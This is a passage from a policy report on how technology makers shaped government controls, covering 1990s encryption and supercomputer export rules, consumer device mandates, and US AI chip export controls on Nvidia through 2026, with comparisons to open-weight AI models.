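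Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, in 1991. It soon spread abroad, which showed how hard the controls were to enforce, but few people found it easy to use. McConnell remembered it as "background noise" in policy discussions and said officials worried much more about commercial products that millions of people would use without thinking about it.

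McConnell said his committee never mentioned the court cases as relevant to key escrow in the papers it sent to senior officials. But Richard George, a former NSA technical director, called the rulings the main reason for the retreat. Both men were describing the period before Bernstein won on appeal in 1999, a ruling that may have worried officials more.

The courts probably had the most effect on the rule for published source code. That rule was limited to code without a licence fee, and it gave people like Bernstein, who wanted to publish code, most of what they had asked for. It did little for the main business of Microsoft and most other coalition members, who wanted to sell products.

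Civil-liberties groups led the campaign against Clipper and supported Bernstein. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, thought they were much less formidable without the companies. The groups' influence is hard to separate from that of the companies, because technology companies also gave money to some of the groups. In a joint statement with two other organizations, the EFF (1998) welcomed the companies' new coalition but still described court cases as the best hope of reform.

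In 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found more than 500 foreign companies, in nearly 70 countries, that made or distributed such products. Foreign governments refused to join an international system of key escrow, and the European Commission rejected the idea in October 1997. Without such a system, American companies would have had to sell products that the US government could unlock, and their customers could have bought others instead.

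The companies' lobbying therefore worked partly because much of what they said was true, though they could still exaggerate. One institute estimated the cost of the controls at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, a range too wide to be very useful. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that nobody looked closely at the claim that foreigners would refuse escrowed products, and that nobody would have trusted NSA market research that contradicted it.

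The encryption case fits the four checks for vendor influence well. The companies opposed the government's first proposal, campaigned for years and offered an alternative, and policy then moved towards their position. Other causes also favoured looser controls, and by 1999 the spread of foreign products would probably have forced some relaxation even without the companies. But the controls had survived the early protests, PGP and Patel's first rulings, so the companies probably made the change come sooner and go further.

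Jarvis and Martin found that Microsoft, a software company, dominated the lobbying, and that its most visible ally was RSA, which also sold software. The hardware vendors Intel, Sun, IBM and Apple supported the campaign, but some of them had also volunteered to develop key recovery.

### The computer thresholds

The government also controlled exports of powerful computers, which can help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The figure is a calculated maximum, like the TOPS figures in advertisements for NPUs, and gives little information about memory or the connections between processors.

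A company needed a licence to export a computer whose performance was above a set threshold. From 1996 the threshold depended on the buyer's country. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea were practically impossible. Most of the argument concerned a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. This table gives the thresholds for civilian buyers in that group, though the first two thresholds applied more generally. The figures come mostly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

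| Announced | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

Some changes took effect months after their announcement. The 1995 decision, for example, came into force in January 1996, and the 2002 decision in March 2002.

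The threshold rose 27-fold for civilian buyers and 95-fold for military ones. The rise from 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS that people sometimes cite starts from the 1995 threshold for military buyers, which rose to 6,500 in 1999 before the government stopped distinguishing between military and civilian buyers in 2000. Even the civilian threshold doubled about every 15 months, faster than the number of transistors on a chip, which typically doubled every two years. Computer makers were also putting more processors into each machine.

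### What the computer makers argued

Computer makers lobbied through groups such as the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the industry's main arguments were that foreign companies would sell comparable machines if Americans couldn't, that MTOPS no longer measured what a computer could do, and that export sales paid for research that the US military increasingly relied on.

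Ordinary computers did overtake the old limits. In 2004 most new desktop PCs reached between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1995 thresholds a company would have needed a licence to sell many office PCs to China. But an old threshold could still cover computers with military uses. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a story that American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a computer of 958 MTOPS.

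The final increase closely matched the performance of servers using Itanium, a processor Intel was then introducing. A popular type of server with 32 of these processors performed at about 190,000 MTOPS. IT World Canada reported that the Bush administration expected such machines to flood the market in early 2002, and concluded that other countries would supply them if the United States didn't.

By 2004 the sales at stake were modest. China bought $780 million of American computers and components that year, about 3% of the industry's exports of these goods. In the 2004 financial year, companies applied for licences to sell China only $35 million worth of computer equipment, technology and software. That figure is low partly because the government had already freed most products from licensing, which suggests that the industry had won most of what it needed.

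### Congress and the auditors

Congress tried to slow the loosening of controls on computers. Several American computers had reached weapons laboratories without the required licences, including 16 IBM machines at a Russian nuclear centre and a Sun machine at a Chinese military institute. In late 1997 Congress used the defence act for the 1998 financial year to tighten the rules on computer exports to China, Russia and similar countries.

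Under the act, companies had to notify the Commerce Department before they exported any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Officials had to check on the computers after delivery. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS limit, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months.

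These requirements delayed the loosening but didn't stop it. Congress shortened the waiting time in 2000, and presidents kept raising the limits. Inspectors also fell behind, with about 700 overdue checks by January 2002. Yet the industry couldn't get the act repealed. Clinton recommended repeal as he left office in January 2001, but the House rejected it in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office, repeatedly criticized the reasons given for the higher thresholds. The 1995 decision relied heavily on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, which concluded that the government could not effectively control computers below 7,000 MTOPS. GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* found significant limitations in the study. The report also noted that exporters now had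 to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was especially hard in China.

GAO also found that officials hadn't worked out what particular countries could do with the computers, except in nuclear weapons programmes. In 2000 it reported that the administration had justified new thresholds by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO asked for a more thorough analysis of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS.

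But in December 2000 GAO also reported that the controls were ineffective, because other countries could connect many cheaper computers into a cluster that did the work of a restricted one. It called MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure.

The computer case is weaker evidence of vendor influence than the encryption case. The companies wanted higher thresholds, but so did the Clinton administration, and by January 2001 Clinton supported ending the controls altogether. Faster chips and clustering also explain much of the change. Congress is a better test of the companies' influence because many members disagreed with the industry, and the companies failed to get the 1997 rules repealed there. They may have had more influence on specific thresholds, since officials set at least one to fit a machine that was about to go on sale.

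### Comparison with open weights

Like encryption software, open-weight models can be copied freely, reach a mass market, and have capable foreign suppliers. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, a purely American restriction would face the same objection as the 40-bit limit, that users could turn to foreign suppliers.

Officials in the 1990s saw some advantage in American encryption products even when criminals might use them. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Jarvis and Martin that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy American products than ones the government knew nothing about. Supporters of American open-weight models can similarly argue that if foreigners are going to use open-weight models anyway, it is better for them to use American models than Chinese ones.

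The computer thresholds are a closer comparison for rules based on a model's size. A fixed number soon covers ordinary products, and users can get round it by combining smaller machines or, with AI, by getting more out of smaller models. A government would have to revise the number often. Current controls on AI chips, covered in a later section, have similar problems.

The success of free encryption is weak evidence that unrestricted AI models would be safe, because the harms are different. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a crime but doesn't carry one out, and weakening it exposes innocent users. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to use the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and so steal passwords. A capable AI model can also protect people, for instance by finding flaws in their software, but someone else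 can use the same model to attack them. Removing information about how to make a biological weapon from a model would not expose its ordinary users the way export-grade keys did.

The 1999 settlement was also less permissive than people often remember. Commercial encryption products still had to pass a government review before export, which is closer to testing a model before release than to having no rule. Only published source code was exempt from review. Open-weight developers would prefer to follow the precedent for source code, but whether the First Amendment protects weights as it protected Bernstein's program is a separate legal question.

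The companies' task was harder in the 1990s because they had to change existing rules. Jim Dempsey, who worked on encryption policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jarvis and Martin that inertia favoured the government then but favours industry in today's encryption debate. Inertia also favours industry on open weights, so hardware vendors could get the outcome they want with much less influence than the encryption companies needed.

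## When have governments forced controls into consumer devices, and when have makers stopped them?

Export controls limit what a company can sell abroad, while a device mandate is a law that requires makers to build a given control into their products, including those they sell at home. Governments have passed several mandates against makers' wishes, mostly when the control helped buyers or at least took nothing away from them. Makers have usually defeated, narrowed or escaped controls that would have stopped owners from doing something they wanted.

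### The Betamax ruling

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in the United States in 1975, and the film studios Universal and Disney sued it the next year. They argued that viewers who taped television programmes infringed copyright, and that Sony was liable because it sold them the recorders. A federal appeals court agreed in 1981 and suggested that Sony might have to pay damages or a continuing royalty. Sony would probably have passed much of that cost on to its customers.

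The Supreme Court overturned the decision in January 1984 by five votes to four. It held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use, a kind of copying that the law permits, and that a company can sell a copying machine that has substantial lawful uses. The studios had also asked Congress for a royalty on video recorders and blank tapes, but Congress never passed one.

One justice's vote could have changed the result, so the case doesn't show that Sony had much political power. But millions of households owned recorders by 1984, and a ban would have been very unpopular. The studios also profited from the machine they had fought. Leslie Vadasz, an executive vice president of Intel, told U.S. senators in 2002 (*Senate Hearing 107-1154*) that Americans had spent about $11 billion on videocassettes the year before, over $2 billion more than the cinema box office. He used the example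 to argue that Hollywood's fears about computers were mistaken too.

### Digital tape and the computer exemption

On ordinary cassettes, each copy of a copy sounded worse than the last. Digital audio tape, which electronics companies developed in the 1980s, didn't have this flaw, and music copyright owners sued Sony over the technology in 1990. The two sides settled and then both supported the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, according to Gonzalez (2000) in *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc*.

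The Act required every digital audio recorder to include a copy control. A recorder could copy an original disc any number of times, but it marked each copy with a code that prevented compliant recorders from copying it again. Makers and importers also had to pay copyright owners a 2% royalty on each recorder. In return, the Act protected makers from copyright suits over home recording, which is probably why they agreed to it.

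The Act applied only to devices whose recording function was mainly for copying music, so it left out computers. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player that copied MP3 files from a PC. The record companies sued and lost. O'Scannlain (1999), the appeals judge in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, explained that the Act covered copies of discs and tapes that held only sound, whereas a hard drive also held programs. A lower court had warned that this would let any recorder escape the Act by passing its music through a computer. O'Scannlain replied that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

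Digital tape and MiniDisc recorders never became popular in the United States, and the royalties were disappointingly low. The record companies had won a control on machines that few people bought, while the computer, which most people would use to copy music, was exempt. The computer industry has kept defending that exemption. DisCo's *The D.C. Circuit Rejects Sweeping Interpretation of Audio Home Recording Act*, a post on a computer trade association's blog, describes a later ruling against an interpretation that would have imposed fees and technical mandates on laptops and smartphones.

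### The Hollings bill

By 2002 people were sharing films over the internet, and some studios wanted Congress to regulate computers as well. In March Senator Ernest Hollings, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002) with five co-sponsors. The bill would have applied to any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form or lets people see or hear them, which includes nearly every computer and many programs.

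Makers, consumer groups and copyright owners would have had a year to agree on a security standard, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would then have made binding. If they failed to agree, the FCC would have had about 13 months to write its own. Once the rule took effect, nobody could have sold a new device without the approved protection.

The day before Hollings held a hearing in February, the heads of IBM, Microsoft, Motorola, Intel and five other companies wrote to the studios offering to work on voluntary solutions, as McCullagh reported in *High-Tech* (2002). Supporters of a mandate said an "eighty cent chip" could meet its requirements. Adding one to each of the roughly 130 million PCs sold worldwide that year would have cost about $100 million, less than 3% of Intel's research and development spending in 2001.

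Intel's chief executive rejected the estimate. Barrett (2002), in *Testimony of Mr. Craig R. Barrett*, told senators that nobody could price the chip because no known technology could stop people sharing unprotected files. A computer can't distinguish a home movie from a Hollywood film unless the film carries a hidden mark. Without one, it would have to block uncertified home movies or compare every file with a vast database of copyrighted works. Barrett expected computer companies to bear the whole burden, including slower products and angry customers.

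At Hollings's hearing in February, Vadasz had said that the information technology industry was more than 20 times the size of the media industry. His written figures were $600 billion and $35 billion, a ratio of about 17. The real ratio was even lower, because the first figure covered everything people spent on computing, while the second covered only the value that the film industry added to the economy. Vadasz also asked the government to leave the industry alone. Hollings was unimpressed and reminded him that the government had put $900 million into Sematech, a research consortium that helped American chip makers.

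The bill died in committee, as most bills do, so its failure alone is weak evidence of Intel's influence. But the computer companies had an important ally in Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, which was responsible for copyright law. A week before Hollings introduced the bill, Leahy (2002), in *Testimony of The Honorable Patrick Leahy*, called a mandate "wrong-headed" and argued that a single government standard might not suit all copyright owners either. His opposition and the companies' campaign were probably enough to stop the bill.

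### The broadcast flag

Intel's Barrett and Vadasz both accepted that the government might need a narrow rule for digital television, and the FCC adopted one in November 2003. Broadcasters could add a code, the broadcast flag, to a digital programme. Televisions and computers that could receive digital broadcasts, if made from 1 July 2005, would have to recognize the code and stop their owners from passing the programme on over the internet.

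Film studios and broadcasters supported the broadcast flag, while makers and buyers of the devices would have paid for it. Philips, which made televisions, told the FCC that the agency had no power to impose such a rule. Nine organizations representing libraries and consumers then took the FCC to court and won eight weeks before the rule would have applied. Judge Edwards (2005), who wrote the ruling in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al*, found that Congress had let the FCC regulate a television only while it was receiving a broadcast, so the FCC could not require the flag, which had no effect until the broadcast was over.

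The groups had to prove that the rule would harm at least one of their members, and at first the court wasn't satisfied. It let the case continue because of a later statement from a librarian at North Carolina State University, who described helping a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language television show online for a course.

Makers escaped the flag because other parties sued and the FCC lacked the power to require it, not because of its cost. Congress could have granted that power, as it had in 1962 when it let the FCC regulate which channels televisions must receive. The studios asked for such a law, but Congress didn't pass one.

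### The V-chip

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required new televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to include a V-chip, which blocks programmes rated above a limit set by a parent. Broadcasters send the rating with each programme. The FCC gave makers until January 2000 to put the chip in all new sets of that size.

The V-chip cost television makers a few dollars per set at most. An earlier law already required televisions to decode captions for deaf viewers, and the ratings were sent in the same part of the signal. The networks fought the V-chip harder than the television makers did, because they feared that advertisers would avoid programmes rated violent. The networks lost mainly because parents were worried about violence on television, President Clinton backed the V-chip, and viewers who didn't want it could ignore it.

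In a 2001 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research charity, only 7% of parents said they had used the V-chip, which blocks television programs based on their ratings. The law requiring V-chips in televisions passed, but it did little to change what children watched.

### California's anti-theft switch

In August 2014 California passed a law requiring smartphones made from July 2015 onward to have a feature that lets owners disable a stolen phone remotely. Makers had to offer the feature during initial setup, but owners could turn it off.

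Makers had to pay for the software, but Apple had already released its own version, Activation Lock, in September 2013. iPhone robberies in San Francisco fell by 38% over the next six months, according to New York's attorney general, though other causes may have contributed. Police chiefs and prosecutors could therefore cite Activation Lock as a working example.

The mobile networks' trade association led the opposition to the bill. San Francisco's district attorney accused the networks of trying to protect the money they made from selling theft insurance. The state Senate rejected the bill in April 2014 but passed it two weeks later, after its sponsor postponed the start date and left out tablets. Apple and Microsoft then dropped their objections. The law probably passed because the feature was popular and the biggest makers had little reason to keep fighting something they already planned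 to sell.

### The common charger

The European Union's common charger law was a clearer defeat for a maker. It required phones, tablets, cameras and several other devices sold from December 2024 to charge through a USB-C port, and extended the rule to laptops in April 2026. Apple, which used its own Lightning connector on iPhones, argued that a compulsory standard would hold back new designs and that making old cables useless would create waste.

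The European Commission had tried a voluntary agreement in 2009, which Apple signed but could satisfy by offering an adapter. The Commission estimated that the compulsory version would save consumers €250 million a year on unnecessary chargers. That is just over half a euro per person, so few people would campaign for it. The law still passed the European Parliament by 602 votes to 13, because officials kept pressing for it and Apple had few allies. Most other phone makers already used USB-C, as did Apple's own laptops and many of its tablets.

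Apple put USB-C in the iPhone 15 worldwide in September 2023, more than a year before the EU's deadline. Making two versions of the phone would have cost more than putting USB-C in all of them.

### Controls that makers chose

Makers have also restricted their own products when no law required it. The most important example is signed software. A company uses a secret key to sign a program digitally, and the device holds a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them. If someone changes the program or tries to run one the company hasn't approved, the check fails and the device won't run it.

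Since Apple opened its App Store in 2008, ordinary iPhone owners have been able to install only apps that Apple has approved. This limits them far more than the V-chip limits television viewers, but it keeps out a lot of malicious software. Apple accepted the restriction because it controls the approvals and takes a commission of up to 30% on many sales.

Signed software weakens the claim that makers can't control what a device runs, but it doesn't answer Barrett's objection. A signature shows who approved a file, not what the file contains, so it couldn't have told a computer whether an unsigned film was a pirated copy. (A device check on AI models would face the same difficulty.)

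Customers have made companies abandon other controls. In 1999 Intel gave each Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read, partly so that online shops could identify their customers. Privacy groups called for a boycott, and Intel left the number out of its next generation of PC processors. In 2002 Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, cited the backlash as a warning of how customers would react to copyright scanning.

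Apple had a similar experience with a plan, announced in August 2021, to check iPhone users' photos for known child abuse images. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, an iPhone would have converted it into a short code and compared that code with those of the known images. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would have reviewed the photos. Civil-liberties groups and security researchers warned that governments could make Apple search for other material. Apple postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022.

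### Apple's encrypted backups in Britain

On the day it abandoned photo scanning, Apple announced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of a customer's iCloud data, including backups. The keys stay on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read the data even if a court orders it to.

The British government then used the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to give Apple a "technical capability notice". *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that such a notice requires a company to keep the ability to help when officials have a warrant, which can include removing encryption that the company applied. The notice doesn't itself authorize surveillance. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal, but it can't reveal the notice without the government's permission.

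The *Washington Post* reported the demand in February 2025 and said it covered users worldwide. Apple didn't build a way in. It stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain, and Apple told customers that it had never built a backdoor and never would. It also challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges now hearing the dispute, set out what happened next:

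- In July 2025 a British official told the *Financial Times* that the US vice president was very annoyed and that the Home Office would have to back down.
- In August Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.
- In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order the month before.
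- The tribunal later dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

The new demand covers only users in Britain, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). American pressure is the most likely reason for the narrower scope, since the change protects Americans and does nothing for British customers. The secrecy rules made it harder for Apple to find other allies. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but not Congress.

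On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple has received an encryption notice, a fact the government had refused to admit for almost two years. A government spokesperson said the notice simply requires Apple to keep its existing ability to help the police (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have brought a separate challenge.

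Neither Apple nor the British government has won so far. British customers who hadn't turned on Advanced Data Protection before Apple withdrew it still can't turn it on, which gives the government part of what it wanted. But there is no public evidence that Apple has built a way to access the data of people who use the feature.

### What separates the mandates that passed

| Control | Result | Direct cost per device | What the owner would lose | Main supporters |
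|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability or royalty for video recorders | Makers won | Unknown | Cheap recorders, or any at all | Film studios |
| Copy limits on digital recorders | Compromise | 2% royalty and a copy control | Copies of copies | Record companies, then makers too |
| V-chip | Government won | A few dollars at most | Nothing, unless someone turned it on | Parents and the president |
| Hollings bill | Makers won | 80 cents, or impossible to estimate | Free use of their own files | Film studios |
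| Broadcast flag | Makers escaped | Disputed | Sharing programmes online | Film studios and broadcasters |
| Anti-theft switch | Government won | Very little | Nothing | Police and prosecutors |
| Common charger | Government won | Little after the redesign | Use of old cables | European officials and consumers |
| Access to encrypted backups | Undecided | Little | Protection from anyone with access to Apple's systems | Police and intelligence agencies |

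Cost per device does little to explain which controls makers have stopped. The Hollings bill might have cost less per device than the V-chip, if its supporters were right about the price of the chip it would have needed. Makers who complain about cost may really be worried about losing customers, as Intel was after the backlash against the Pentium III's serial number.

Loss of function is a much better way to distinguish the successful mandates from the failed ones. The three mandates that governments won left devices able to do almost everything they did before. The controls that makers defeated or escaped, such as the Clipper chip, would have restricted owners for somebody else's benefit. By this test, location checks in AI chips should be easier to impose than checks on which AI models a laptop may run, because an honest buyer would lose less function.

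Makers have quietly adopted some controls and kept them. Many colour laser printers mark each page with tiny dots that identify the machine, and Adobe Photoshop blocks users from opening images of many banknotes. These controls probably lasted because few customers noticed them or wanted to copy money.

Backing from a rich industry was not enough to force controls on device makers. The film studios got a bill introduced and persuaded the FCC to adopt the broadcast flag, but neither took effect. The record companies got a law only by giving makers something in return. Public support seems to have mattered more, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the control's function, since people tend to like controls that help them. Makers were also more united when a control threatened what their products could do. Nine large companies opposed copyright mandates together, while Apple fought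 the common charger almost alone.

Rules set in a large market only sometimes spread elsewhere. The European Union changed the iPhone's connector worldwide, and California's law helped make anti-theft locks standard across the United States. But when another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores from 2024, Apple allowed them on iPhones in the EU but not worldwide. It also withdrew Advanced Data Protection only in Britain. A company can vary software by country quite cheaply, so one government's rule is likely to spread only if the control is built into the hardware or customers elsewhere want it too.

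The table covers only eight cases, all of them famous, and would not include mandates that nobody fought or that officials never dared to propose. Two of the makers' successes also depended on close or unusual court cases. The table might show two more restrictions that makers failed to stop if one more justice had sided with the studios in 1984 and the librarian in North Carolina had not come forward.

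## How far have chip makers shaped limits on their own exports since 2022?

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and Nvidia has opposed most of the restrictions. Officials twice tightened the rules after Nvidia designed chips that complied with them. But in 2025 President Trump agreed to let the company sell China the H20, a chip his officials had blocked three months earlier, and then the much faster H200. By December 2026 Congress was close to limiting his power to approve such sales.

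### Chips designed to fit the rules

Under the October 2022 rule, a company needed a licence to sell China a chip that reached two limits at once. The first was a total processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 ran at 624 TOPS on 8-bit numbers, so it scored 624 × 8 = 4,992. The second limit was a speed of 600 GB per second for exchanging data with other chips, which was exactly the A100's speed.

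Nvidia only had to get below one of the two export limits. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 GB per second. In 2023 it got around the limits in the same way with the H800, made from the faster H100. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s. V3 underlies R1, the open-weight model that frightened chip investors in January 2025.

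In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using data exchange speed to decide which chips needed export licences, so the A800 and H800 needed them too. It also set lower performance limits for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance score of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density.

The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing performance but more memory bandwidth, at 4,000 GB per second compared with 3,350. Memory bandwidth largely determines how fast a language model can generate text, and the 2023 rule did not limit it. The H20 was therefore good for inference, though weak for training.

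Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around her limits, she would restrict it the next day. Nvidia's H20, which was redesigned in this way, still stayed on sale in China for more than a year. Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong was $17.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia kept this business without getting the rules changed, because it could redesign a chip faster than officials could revise a limit.

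### Consumer graphics cards

The 2023 rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, unless they scored 4,800 or more. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,285, so it was not exempt. In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, with 11% fewer processing cores and a score of about 4,700. The company later made a similar version of the RTX 5090.

Many people also use gaming cards to run open-weight models at home, so the exemption leaves most of that hardware unrestricted. Congress may go further. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Senator Jim Banks introduced it in April, exempts every product not designed or marketed for data centres, however fast it is, though the Commerce Department's own limits would still apply to the fastest cards. The existing exemption suits Nvidia, but officials also had good reason to spare millions of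 gamers who pose little risk.

### The Diffusion Rule and the H20

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published a rule that extended the controls to most of the world. Under this AI Diffusion Rule, 18 close allies could buy chips freely, about 120 other countries faced caps, and China and Russia stayed blocked. (The rule also covered the weights of some closed models but not open-weight ones, which a later section discusses.)

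Nvidia attacked the rule the day it came out. Oracle also opposed it, Microsoft asked for changes, and several governments whose countries faced caps complained. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Trump was then visiting the Gulf states, which wanted to buy large numbers of American chips. He probably had enough reasons of his own to drop his predecessor's rule.

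Nvidia's influence is easier to see with the H20 chip, though it did not always work. On 9 April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had shelved a plan to restrict the chip after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Nvidia later disclosed that officials had told it that same day that the H20 would need an export licence. It expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use.

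In July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

Nvidia and the administration argued that a ban on H20 sales would lead Chinese companies to depend on Huawei's technology, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, opposed lifting the ban. The brokerage Webull's news feed linked the decision to lift it to a trade dispute over China's limits on exports of rare-earth metals, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the chip sales were part of the trade negotiations. Huang may have persuaded Trump that allowing H20 sales would give up little, but Trump also needed a concession to offer China.

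### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

In 2025 Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made Nvidia and AMD offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate put it into its version of the defence bill, the NDAA. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so members often attach other measures to it.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill, which Nvidia opposed. It would have given their cloud businesses priority over Chinese buyers while chips were scarce. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve anyone else.

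In early December, negotiators left the measure out. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a massive win for Nvidia. The White House reportedly opposed the measure after Nvidia protested, according to The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025).

The defence bill did not include the provision that Nvidia strongly opposed, but Congress was still willing to act against China that month. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Biotech, Investments Are on Track to Face New US Curbs* (2025) reports that the same bill kept measures against Chinese biotechnology companies and against American investment in Chinese AI.

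On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20.

The permission added little to Nvidia's revenue. The government granted licences in May 2026, and Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In November, Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling the chip in China.

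### Three bills in 2026

On 4 December 2025, before Trump announced his decision on the H200, senators proposed halting licences for more advanced chips for at least 30 months (Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025)). Two weeks later, in response to Trump's decision, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress 30 days to review proposed sales. His committee approved it in January with a ban of at least two years on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200 (Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026)).

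In March the committee voted 42–0 for the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track where exported AI chips go. In April it advanced more export bills. By then Congress was also considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the machines their companies sell to Chinese chip makers.

By mid-July senators had agreed to include all three bills in their draft of the defence bill and had cut the Blackwell ban to 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Democrats then blocked debate on the whole defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, so it stalled until after the November elections.

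The industry used the delay to lobby. On 3 September, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, urged congressional leaders to keep chip tracking out of the bill. They argued that even the appearance of more government control would make foreign buyers distrust American products. Roll Call notes that Anthropic did not join the industry's lobbying against the bills. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were also asking the Trump administration to remove or soften the measures. Mills wrote for a small AI news site, but the account fits the companies' interests and their trade group's letter.

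### How a chip can show where it is

The dispute over tracking was partly technical. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and returns the signed number, and the server times the reply.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. That rules out mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. The method does not reveal the chip's exact address or what its owner is running on it. It also cannot find a disconnected chip, although a chip that stops replying would give inspectors a reason to visit.

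The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *Congress moves towards tighter limits on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said tracking processors was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require many of its cloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This offer weakens Nvidia's earlier claim that tracking might not be feasible, but a system of its own design may suit the company better than one designed by officials. Computer companies made a similar voluntary offer on copy protection in 2002.

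### The Megaspeed scandal

In November 2026 news organizations reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The US government suspects it of helping China obtain restricted Nvidia chips. US authorities also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing denies.

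Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the company reinstated him 11 days later with help from Trump and Vice President Vance. On 1 December he told House investigators that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy (Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026)) and that he had never given her confidential information (CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026)).

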